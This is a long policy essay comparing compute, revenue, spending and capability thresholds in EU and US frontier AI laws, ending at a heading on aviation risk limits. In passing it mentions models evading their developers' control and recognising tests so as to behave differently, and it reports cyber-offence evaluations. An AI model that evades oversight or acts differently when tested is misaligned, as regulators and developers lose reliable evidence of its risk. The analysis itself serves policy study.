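The EU's lowest compute threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is an indication that a model is "general-purpose" and therefore subject to duties on documentation and copyright. The Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. It said it raised the threshold because the models below 10^23 in its original sample had come from academic groups and non-profits, which it didn't consider representative of the models the Act should cover. A model below the threshold is still general-purpose if it turns out to be versatile, and a system trained with 10^24 FLOP isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

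The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* confirms that the July 2026 amendments kept this figure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, so the duty can arise before training starts.

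The provider can try to rebut the presumption, but it has to supply the evidence and must comply with the duties in the meantime. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a well-guarded model still poses the risk. It can instead argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, which gets easier every year because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models at the time, while the threshold stays at 10^25. A developer whose model only just crosses the threshold in December 2026 therefore has a good case for rebutting the presumption.

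For models below the threshold, the Commission can designate one as posing systemic risk under Annex XIII. AGORA's copy of the Act lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy;
- the kinds of input and output, including biological sequences;
- benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools;
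- the model's effect on the EU market through its reach;
- the number of registered end users.

The only figure in the annex is the 10,000 business users, and the criteria have no weights. A provider can work out whether its model's training compute has crossed 10^25 FLOP, but not whether the Commission will designate the model. But the Commission needs this discretion to cover models like DeepSeek-V3, which matched much more expensive models with a third of the threshold compute.

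When a company modifies someone else's model, its duties can depend on what it can learn about the original training compute. Suppose a start-up uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP for further training of an open model that originally took 3 × 10^25. That is a sixth of the original compute, below the one-third threshold, so the start-up does not become a provider. But if it can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the model is one with systemic risk, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 instead. The start-up exceeds that and takes on the duties for systemic risk. Developers of open models can prevent this by publishing their training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

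### America's thresholds

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as "substantially harmonized", and all three use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. California set the pattern with SB 53, which gives all developers of frontier models some duties and adds more for those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year (Mayer Brown, 2025).

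California's revenue test was a late addition. A State Assembly committee set it at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. A later analysis (California State Assembly, 2025) lists the increase to $500 million among several changes made to answer the bill's opponents. Neither figure was based on an estimate of how dangerous a developer becomes at a given revenue.

A developer's revenue includes its affiliates' revenue, so a loss-making laboratory owned by a large retailer counts as large. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines an affiliate by direct or indirect control, and the Illinois General Assembly used the same words. An investor with a minority stake and no control doesn't count as an affiliate.

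Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards Illinois's 10^26 threshold, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The American definitions have no equivalent of the one-third rule, so it is unclear whether a company has "trained" a frontier model if it makes a small change to an open model that somebody else trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The FRONTIER Act counts "the original training run" and later changes together without specifying whose original run it means. On a broad reading, a bank that adapts such a model for its call centre could become a frontier developer.

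That bill also contains a misprint. In the U.S. House of Representatives version, the threshold reads 10✖26, or 260 operations, which is far too few to process a single token. A court would surely read it as 10^26, but a drafter should fix it before a vote.

The bill's spending test counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, whether the accounts treat it as an expense or an investment. The spending and revenue tests both cover the previous 36 months and are recalculated on the first day of each month.

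Two hypothetical developers show how much the choice of test matters. Both have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developer A earned $600 million last year, its first year of sales, and has spent $800 million on AI over the past three years. Over the same three years, Developer B earned $60 million and spent $3 billion on AI.

Only A is large under the Illinois law, because B's revenue is far below $500 million. Only B is large under the federal bill, because it passes both the revenue and spending tests, while A easily passes the revenue test but falls $200 million short on spending. Neither is close to the tier that would need an IVO. If Congress passed the bill and it displaced the Illinois law, A would lose its audit duty and B would gain one, even if their models stayed the same.

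The federal result is better, because B is putting far more into building new models. But the bill requires a developer to meet both the spending and revenue tests, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion without selling anything would escape the audit. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had already raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. The revenue test is presumably meant to protect firms that can't afford to comply, but a firm that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford a $1 million audit.

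The timing also differs. A developer with no revenue in 2028 and $4 billion in 2029 wouldn't count as large in Illinois until January 2030. Under the federal bill, it could count as large within a month of meeting both tests. It would then have 90 days to publish its framework and hire an auditor, provided the bill's initial one-year grace period had ended.

### Why compute became the usual test

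In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler made the fullest early case for using compute to trigger notification and closer study. They advised against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, points out that a developer can estimate compute for its own budget before training but can measure the alternatives only later: test results after development and the number of users after release.

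Outsiders can also check compute. A cloud provider has records of how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which an auditor can compare with the developer's estimate. Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with New York City's hiring law, under which employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. The contrast somewhat overstates how easily outsiders can check compute, since a developer that owns its data centres may hold the only records.

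The monetary cost of training is closely related to compute, and legislators have tried combining the two. SB 1047 required a new model to exceed both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in cost. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would cover a model that exceeded *either* figure. At $2 per chip-hour the two thresholds nearly coincide, but if the price of computing halved, a 10^26 run would cost $56 million, and only the Illinois bill's formula would cover it.

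### What training compute misses

Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models soon overtook. By the 6ND formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed it the following spring, took about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much.

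Better training methods and data explain gains like this. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was probably the first model above 10^25 FLOP. If the trend continued for the 45 months to December 2026, a developer could now match it with about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. The paper's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the compute needed could have fallen by a factor of anywhere from 9 to about 500.

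Whoever maintains the threshold therefore has to choose whether to lower or raise it over time. It should fall if the worry is a particular dangerous ability, because that ability will take less compute to produce, but rise if the aim is to cover only the leading developers. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the EU legislature called 10^25 an initial threshold, to be adjusted for algorithmic improvements and better hardware. It also wanted thresholds to be "strong predictors" of capability and risk, but these criteria do not settle whether the threshold should rise or fall.

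Distillation lets a developer train a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher" model. Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 100 billion parameters for each token it generates. Generating 10 trillion tokens of training text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student with 10 billion parameters on that text takes another 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's rules count both of these amounts but not the teacher's own training, so the student's total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU threshold. The student could still have much of the teacher's ability.

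Counting all of the teacher's training compute would be no better, since even a tiny student would then appear to have used 5 × 10^26 operations. As a compromise, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. A cost test like this at least keeps distilled models from being automatically exempt.

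Reinforcement learning can push a model over a compute threshold after its initial training. In this stage the model attempts many tasks, and the developer trains it on the attempts that score well. A developer might finish the initial training of a 100-billion-parameter model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. If the model then generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains on all of them, the generation adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the training adds 6 × 10^24. The total is then 1.6 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. American and European rules both count this stage, so a developer that applies the 6ND formula only to its original training text will undercount. The developer may also not know in advance how long this stage will last.

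Training thresholds don't count the computation used to run a model after it is trained. A model can often solve a harder problem by working on it for longer, or by making many attempts and choosing the best. The 100-billion-parameter model uses about 10^14 FLOP for a 500-token reply and 2 × 10^18 for an agent's run of 10 million tokens. The agent's run takes 20,000 times as much computation but doesn't change the developer's legal position. Bommasani and colleagues list this shift from training to use among the developments that make compute a weaker proxy, along with distillation and synthetic data.

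Narrow models also escape the state laws, which cover only models designed for general use. The 2023 US executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general one. ESM3, a protein-design model from 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above that threshold but only about a hundredth of the state laws' 10^26. A model that helped someone design a more dangerous virus could also fall outside those laws. The EU's AI Act might not cover it either, since Annex XIII mentions biological sequences but applies only to general-purpose models.

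The US government's attitude shifted in 2026 in response to what a model could do, and compute had little to do with it. According to CSIS, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April because the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House then briefly explored government review of models before release.

These failures matter much less when compute serves as an initial filter, the use Bommasani and colleagues also favour, than when it serves as a measure of danger. Such a filter suits an audit duty, because a developer wrongly included only has to undergo an audit. Wrongly leaving a developer out is worse, and the EU has an advantage over the American laws here because it can designate smaller models.

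### How many models cross the line

A threshold meant for a few exceptional models can soon cover ordinary ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, a little over two years after GPT-4's release. Far fewer had reached 10^26. By Epoch's estimate, xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was among the first. These counts are partly guesswork because leading companies rarely publish how much compute they use for training.

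Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Even the low ends of these ranges would change the job of a regulator that had expected a dozen notifications.

They also tested a relative threshold, tied to the largest training run so far. The number of models it captured stayed at about 14 to 16 a year. Brundage and colleagues use another relative definition, counting a system as frontier if its performance is within a year of the state of the art. Either approach keeps the group small without anyone updating a number, but it makes a developer's status depend on its rivals. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP can't tell whether it will be covered if a competitor is secretly training with 10^28, and a model could drop out of coverage while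 remaining as dangerous as before.

### Counting the developer instead

Much of the trouble comes from trying to classify individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes regulating the company instead. Coverage would depend on a developer's total spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion a year as an illustrative threshold. A company above the threshold would be covered whether its progress came from larger training runs, reinforcement learning or distillation, and the regulator could examine models it used only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan later contributed to Brundage and colleagues' proposal for auditing whole companies, which uses the same reasoning.

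Anthropic suggested something similar in July 2025 in the transparency framework that CSIS compares with the state bills. It gave two possible cut-offs: annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. Meeting either would be enough, so Developer A would be covered because of its revenue and Developer B because of its spending.

Bommasani and colleagues are wary of general measures of company size, such as headcount and revenue. DeepSeek showed that a fairly small firm can build an influential model, and leading AI developers have few employees by the standards of large companies. Used alone, these measures could also catch a large manufacturer that was only experimenting with AI. The state laws avoid this by also requiring a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but their revenue tests can still miss a small firm with an influential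 model. Spending on AI addresses that problem better than revenue does because it measures the activity the law is concerned with.

Spending is hard to audit, however. DeepSeek's widely quoted cost of $5.6 million for V3 covered only the rental value of the chips used in the final training run, and left out earlier research and experiments. A law based on total spending would include those, but someone would have to divide up shared costs. If a cloud company builds a $10 billion data centre and uses 8% of it for AI development, $800 million counts and the company stays below the FRONTIER Act's lower spending threshold. If it uses 12%, $1.2 billion counts and the company exceeds the threshold. The bill doesn't explain how to make that split, and a developer near the threshold would have an incentive to attribute more of the data centre to serving customers.

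The bill's definition of an affiliate could make this worse. Its literal wording covers only companies linked through an intermediary, so a developer might move some of its spending into a directly owned subsidiary and leave it out of the total. The state definitions close this gap with the words "directly or indirectly". Accountants can handle the rest reasonably well, since they already allocate shared costs for tax and research credits. Few developers will be close enough to $1 billion for the allocation method to decide whether the bill covers them.

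## Capability thresholds: why they are hard to write into a statute

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A statute can use compute, revenue and spending to determine which developers need an auditor, but these don't measure what a model can do. California, New York and Illinois all require large frontier developers to describe their capability thresholds, but let them choose the levels. The EU asks for more detail but also leaves the level to the developer.

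### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

California's SB 53 set the pattern in September 2025 by letting developers define their own capability thresholds. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer may use several tiers, but the clause doesn't require a number, a particular test or a separate threshold for each kind of danger. A developer could write "We treat a model as dangerous when our safety team concludes that it is" and argue that it had described its approach.

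The Illinois General Assembly copied the clause word for word. The version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle their thresholds, which might rule out a one-sentence answer.

The three laws come closest to setting a threshold themselves in their shared definition of catastrophic risk. Besides the figures for deaths and damage, the definition requires one of three kinds of conduct by a model:

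- giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The legislatures named the domains, and for weapons they indicated a rough level of ability. They also excluded information already available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, which provides a baseline for comparison. But they didn't specify what an expert knows or how to test for it.

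In July 2025, a California State Assembly committee proposed that developers disclose when a model exceeded their thresholds and document the safeguards they had added. The enacted law requires summaries of risk assessments and their results. These summaries ought to reveal a crossed threshold, but the law doesn't expressly require the developer to report one.

New York retreated further. Its original RAISE Act prohibited developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The New York State Senate's original bill would also have required developers to describe how their tests covered misuse, later modification and running the model with more computing power. The amended law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, contains neither the prohibition nor this requirement.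 The prohibition had the same weakness as a duty to test "adequately", because nobody had defined "unreasonable". The requirement was more useful, because each of the three factors it listed can change a test result.

The usual defence of this approach is that companies know more than legislators. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench bad policy, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and makes them disclose the evidence to inform later policies. That is reasonable as a first step, but the evidence will be hard to use if every company measures something different.

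### Europe's risk tiers

In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must define tiers for each systemic risk they identify, mainly in terms of what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

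Signatories must also set acceptance criteria, the conditions under which they will treat a risk as low enough to go ahead. They must justify these criteria and leave a safety margin for the limits of their tests and safeguards. All signatories must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

This improves on the American clause. A "measurable" threshold can't exist only in the safety team's judgement, and the safety margin requires the provider to consider error. But the provider still picks the test, the level and the size of the margin. One provider could set its tier at 50% on a hard virology test with a margin of ten points, and another at 70% on an easier test with a margin of two. The Commission could object to the second choice, but it would have no official figure to support its case.

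### One threshold in two companies' words

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold for models that could help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as worded in 2025, set its threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

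A model could cross one of these thresholds and not the other, even though they sound alike. OpenAI's threshold covers creating a threat, while Anthropic's also includes deploying it. A model that could guide a novice through growing a pathogen, but could not help spread it, would cross OpenAI's threshold but, on a literal reading, not Anthropic's.

The two companies also describe the novice differently. OpenAI means anyone with a basic *relevant* technical background, while Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of a novice's background. A civil engineer would fit Anthropic's description but perhaps not OpenAI's.

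The baseline for measuring a model's help may matter most. OpenAI compares that help with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold didn't name a year. If a developer compares each new model with whatever people could already use the month before, a series of small improvements can add up to a very dangerous model without any one release making a "significant" difference. OpenAI's fixed date prevents that, and a legislature could copy it in a few words.

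Neither company attached a number to "meaningful" or "significantly", so even two favourable audit reports wouldn't show which company had set the stricter limit.

### Drafting the whole clause

A legislature that wanted one limit for everybody would have to write much more than the limit itself. Suppose it wants to restrict any model that can do half the laboratory work of making a dangerous pathogen. The wording below is invented.

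| What the law must fix | Possible wording | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task set | 100 tasks drawn at random from a bank that the regulator keeps secret | Whether the tasks resemble what an attacker would have to do |
| Prompting and tools | The highest reasoning setting, with web search and the ability to run code | How much computation "highest" means at each company |
| Number of attempts | One per task | What happens if an attacker tries again |
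| Safeguards | Filters and refusals switched off | Whether good safeguards should let the developer release the model anyway |
| Scoring | Two experts mark each answer against a fixed key | What happens if the key is wrong |
| Margin of error | The limit is 50 tasks out of 100 | Whether a score of 44 shows that the model is below the limit |

The drafter could fill some of these gaps with another sentence, but others involve a choice about how cautious the law should be, which technical detail cannot settle.

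### What a score of 44 shows

Take the last row first. A model solves 44 of the 100 tasks, and the limit is 50. The tasks are only a sample of the work that the law is meant to cover, so the model might have done better or worse on a different 100. If *p* is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is the number of tasks, the usual approximation for a 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With *p* = 0.44 and *n* = 100, the 95% confidence interval is 0.44 ± 0.097, or about 34% to 54%. The model's underlying success rate could be above the 50% limit, so an auditor couldn't report with 95% confidence that it was below.

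The law therefore has to assign the burden of proof. If the developer must show that its model is below the limit, the whole interval has to be under 50, so the highest passing score is 40. If the regulator must show that the model is above the limit, the lowest failing score is 60. A model that scores from 41 to 59 fails under the first rule and passes under the second.

More tasks would narrow the interval. With about 265 tasks, the whole interval around a score of 44% would fall below 50%, while with only 50 tasks it would widen to about 30% to 58%. But good tasks are expensive because experts have to write and check them.

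Another problem is that a developer could retest a model and submit only the lowest score. Suppose a model's true success rate is 52%, slightly over the 50% limit. On any one set of 100 random tasks, it has about a 31% chance of scoring below 50. If the developer could run the test three times with fresh tasks, it would have about a 67% chance of getting at least one passing score. The law would have to make the developer report every run, or let only the regulator start one.

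When in doubt, developers have sometimes chosen caution. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. Two months later, OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT Agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both decisions were sensible, but because the companies make these rules themselves, they could decide differently in the next doubtful case.

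### One success in ten tries

The number of attempts can matter more than the number of tasks. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.10)^10 = 0.65

If a model has an independent 10% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it stays well below a 50% limit when the law counts one attempt but exceeds it when the law counts ten. Another model might always solve one task in ten and never solve the others, so its score would stay at 10% even after ten attempts. A law that set only an average score would treat these two models as equally dangerous.

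The same question arises at the other end of the scale in the results of *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions in families of four similar versions and ran each question six times.

They then calculated several scores from the same answers. "Pass@4" is the chance that at least one of four runs is right, and "pass^4" is the chance that all four are. If a model answers a question correctly in five of its six runs, its ordinary accuracy is 83%, its pass@4 is 100% and its pass^4 is 33%. The strictest score requires four correct runs on each of the four versions, so one wrong answer out of 16 fails the whole family.

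The best five of the 18 models got 96–98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strictest score. A legal threshold of 90% would therefore cover all five on the single-try score but only GPT-6.2 Astra on the strictest one. Small differences also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and 29.4 when the models had to be right every time.

The score the law should use depends on the danger. A hacker can see when an attack has failed and try again, so one success in ten may be enough. A novice following laboratory instructions may have no way to recognise a bad step, so a model that is usually right could still be of little use. A statute that set the same number of attempts for cyberattacks and biology would be wrong for at least one of them.

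### Settings, tools and refusals

Most leading models let the user choose how much computation to spend on reasoning before answering. Kelly and colleagues found that changing this setting alone raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 35% to 68% on their strictest score. For Gemini 4 Neon, the difference between low and very high effort was about one point, which could be due to chance. So a regulator can't test every model at a low setting and add a standard correction.

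Requiring the highest setting is better, but each company defines its own settings, and companies' counts of reasoning tokens aren't comparable either. A developer could also keep a more powerful setting for internal use. The law would have to cover the strongest version anyone at the company can run, and an auditor can check that only with access to the company's systems.

Giving an AI agent more tools does not always improve its results. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web search and 46 without it. GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 21 with web search and 26 without, largely because it made an early sign error in a set of linked problems. Each agent took the full test only once in each condition, and the paper warns that differences of this size could be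 due to chance. A cautious law would count the better of each agent's two results.

A capability threshold also needs a rule for scoring refusals. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless. The researchers counted refusals as failures, which lowered the model's strictest score from 67.4% to 63.0%. On a test about pathogens, a model with good safeguards might refuse nearly everything and score close to zero. That score would be good evidence about the safeguards but would reveal very little about the model's capability, and anyone who stole the model's weights could remove the refusals.

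The sensible solution is to measure ability with the safeguards off and then test the safeguards separately. A developer whose model exceeds the limit might still release it if outsiders fail to get dangerous help from the protected version. But the law then needs a second threshold for how much effort the safeguards must withstand, which raises the same questions about attempts and scoring.

Even a test with complete instructions may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use, because models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently.

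### When the examiners are wrong

Even the answer key, which seems like the easiest part of a test to put in an annex, can contain errors. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then consulted the experts who had supplied the problems. The experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after the corrections the model's answer was right in each of these cases.

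The researchers also found after the final runs that two questions hadn't fully specified their conventions, so they accepted more than one answer. Careful researchers should do this, but a regulator enforcing a fixed annex might not be free to.

On a 50-question test, each error in the answer key can lower a model's score by two percentage points, so three errors could make a score of 98% look like 92%. A developer who wants a high score on a physics test has a reason to report such errors, but a developer facing a legal limit on dangerous abilities benefits from the low score and has no reason to report them. An auditor would have to recheck the answers marked wrong, and fewer people will be able to do so as models overtake the experts who write the tests.

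Simple questions can also be faulty. After removing questions that too many people got wrong, Kelly and colleagues had 251 families of questions left, which people typically answered in a minute or two. They then dropped 115 of these families, nearly half, because of ambiguous wording, incorrect answers, scoring problems or versions that changed the task. If a legislature had put the first draft of this test in an annex, it would have needed an amendment to remove the faulty questions.

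### Eight months in a hacking test

Tests of dangerous abilities also become outdated quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended computer network that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had built for testing. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. That network was hardened, and the institute had not planted a way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised it.

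A threshold based on the hard network would still have served its purpose by flagging two models that the institute thinks support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for cyber risk. But a test that a model passes every time can't distinguish that model from a more capable successor, so the legislature would need a harder test almost immediately.

The institute tested the models with their safeguards off and no one actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute disclosed all this, so researchers can take it into account. But if a release depended on the result, a developer facing a ban would challenge it in court, and might have a fair case about the setup error. On the other hand, a limit that counted only the first attempt would make little sense, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run was $168 and an attacker could make ten attempts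 for about $1,700.

### The argument for a common limit

There are still good reasons to want thresholds in law, the most obvious being comparability. If three developers each report that a model is "below our high-risk threshold", the public can't tell whether any of the models is safer than the others. If all three used the same test with the same settings, their results would at least be on the same scale.

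A developer also has a large financial stake in where it sets the limit, and under the state laws it can loosen that limit later without anyone's approval.

Competition adds to the pressure. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check beforehand that any such change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to announce the change. The clause is understandable, but if every company has one, the least careful developer can set the level for the rest. A statutory limit would bind that developer too, at least where the law applies. This is probably the best argument for a statutory limit, because a single company can't solve the problem by acting in good faith.

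The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours mandatory transparency as a starting point, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The hacking tests support that view. Bommasani and colleagues point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, and the measurement problems above suggest that it is still lacking.

A fixed limit could also do harm. Developers would train and test with it in mind, and might neglect dangers that the chosen tasks didn't cover. A company whose model scored just below the limit could tell a court that it had complied, even if its own staff thought the model was dangerous. The score also wouldn't measure how likely the model was to cause harm.

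These objections are convincing against a statute that bans any model that reaches a certain score, but much weaker against one that requires developers to run the same test and report the results. They also apply more to the test than to the capability it measures. Benchmarks go out of date in months, but help with making a nerve agent was dangerous before large language models existed and will remain so.

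### Splitting the threshold between law and annex

That difference suggests a way to divide the work. The statute could name the domain, the kind of person the model might help and the baseline for comparison, for example "substantial help to a person with an undergraduate science degree in producing a listed pathogen, compared with the tools available in 2021". An annex could then fix the test conditions, including the settings, tools, number of attempts and treatment of refusals. A regulator would be responsible for the test tasks and would replace them as models learned to solve them.

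The tasks themselves can't be in the annex, because developers could then train on them, deliberately or by accident. Kelly and colleagues released only 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private for this reason. But companies are entitled to know what the law requires of them, and the EU's Court of Justice relied on a similar principle when it ordered free access to harmonised standards. Driving tests offer a workable compromise, since learners can read the syllabus but can't see every question in advance. A regulator could publish the subjects, the marking rules and some sample tasks, and let an independent expert inspect the secret tasks.

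A bill in New York would give the regulator a wider choice. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced in May, would require an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to adopt minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028 and to review them every year. The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill doesn't mention capability thresholds, but the office could use the standards to require a particular test or a minimum safety margin.

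Its weakness is the word "unreasonable", which the legislature removed from the RAISE Act and would now leave the regulator to define. That is still better than letting the companies define it, because the regulator would have to put its definition in writing and consult academics, civil society groups and developers. The federal FRONTIER Act would give a similar power to the new Under Secretary of Commerce.

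New York may not need a new law to get comparable results. According to Cooley, the amended RAISE Act already gives the office broad power to make rules, including the power to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could try to use this power to require large developers to report results on a common set of tests, under common conditions, while still letting them choose their own thresholds. Developers might argue that this goes beyond the Act, but the requirement would be modest. After a year or two, the office would know how much scores vary between companies and between settings, which a legislature would want to know before fixing a limit.

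If a legislature does set a capability threshold, it can write consequences that allow for uncertainty in the test scores. In the example with 100 tasks, the ordinary rules would apply to a model that scored 40 or less. A score of 60 or more would require the developer to have strong safeguards in place before release. A model that scored in between would go to an outside assessor, who could run more tasks, try better prompts and recheck the answers marked wrong.

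This resembles the tonnage thresholds in the Seveso directive, which determine how much safety work a site must do but don't ban the chemicals. The model that scored 44 would get a closer examination, and nobody would have to treat the score as proof that it was safe or dangerous.

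## Limits on the probability of harm: what other industries wrote down

A model's test score doesn't show how likely the model is to hurt anyone, and the state frontier AI laws put no limit on that likelihood. Under their shared definition, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The only guide to how likely such an incident must be is the phrase "foreseeable and material risk", which the Illinois General Assembly left undefined.

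A chemical attack is foreseeable whether its probability is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000, and a court might have to decide whether the smaller risk is "material". This ambiguity matters little in the present laws, because they mostly require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk. It would matter much more in a law that set how much of that risk an auditor should accept.

The severity figures are crude too. Under them, 51 serious injuries and five million deaths fall in the same class, although any sensible limit on probability would be far lower for the deaths. The words "single incident" exclude a year of small frauds that together cost $20 billion. The casualty and dollar thresholds are at least roughly consistent. $1 billion divided by 50 is $20 million per victim, which is not far above the figure of about $13 million that the US Department of Transportation has used as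 the value of preventing one death.

### What an assessor would have to estimate

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps nearly the same definition, but would also have a licensed IVO judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To apply that test literally, the IVO would need:

- the chance of each kind of catastrophe with the safeguards in place, including from models the developer uses only internally;
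- the deaths and damage each catastrophe would cause;
- the benefits of the model, less whatever people would have got from a rival model anyway;
- an exchange rate between deaths and benefits.

Koessler and colleagues describe a precedent for the exchange rate, in which maritime regulators worked out how much benefit should offset one expected death. The regulators took the ratio from aviation, which had good statistics and an excellent safety record, and measured benefits by company revenue. An IVO could copy this method, but a medical discovery that a developer gave away would then count for almost nothing.

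The damage estimate can also determine the result on its own. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe, points out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears infinite. No finite benefit could outweigh that, so every model would fail. An IVO would probably cap such outcomes or leave them out, but the bill gives no guidance on which to do.

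Regulators of older industries mostly chose a tolerable frequency of harm in advance rather than weighing benefits case by case. They usually kept the number out of the statute.

| Field | Limit | Where the number appears | What the binding text requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US airliners | 10^-9 per flight hour for each catastrophic type of failure | Guidance | Such failures must be "extremely improbable" |
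| US nuclear power | Core damage no more than about once in 10,000 reactor-years | Staff guidance, under a policy statement | "Adequate protection" of the public |
| UK nuclear power | Yearly risk of death to a member of the public: unacceptable above 10^-4, broadly acceptable below 10^-6 | Guidance | Reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" |
| Dutch hazardous sites | Yearly risk of death at a home: 10^-6, or one in a million | Government decree | The number itself |

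### One in a billion flight hours

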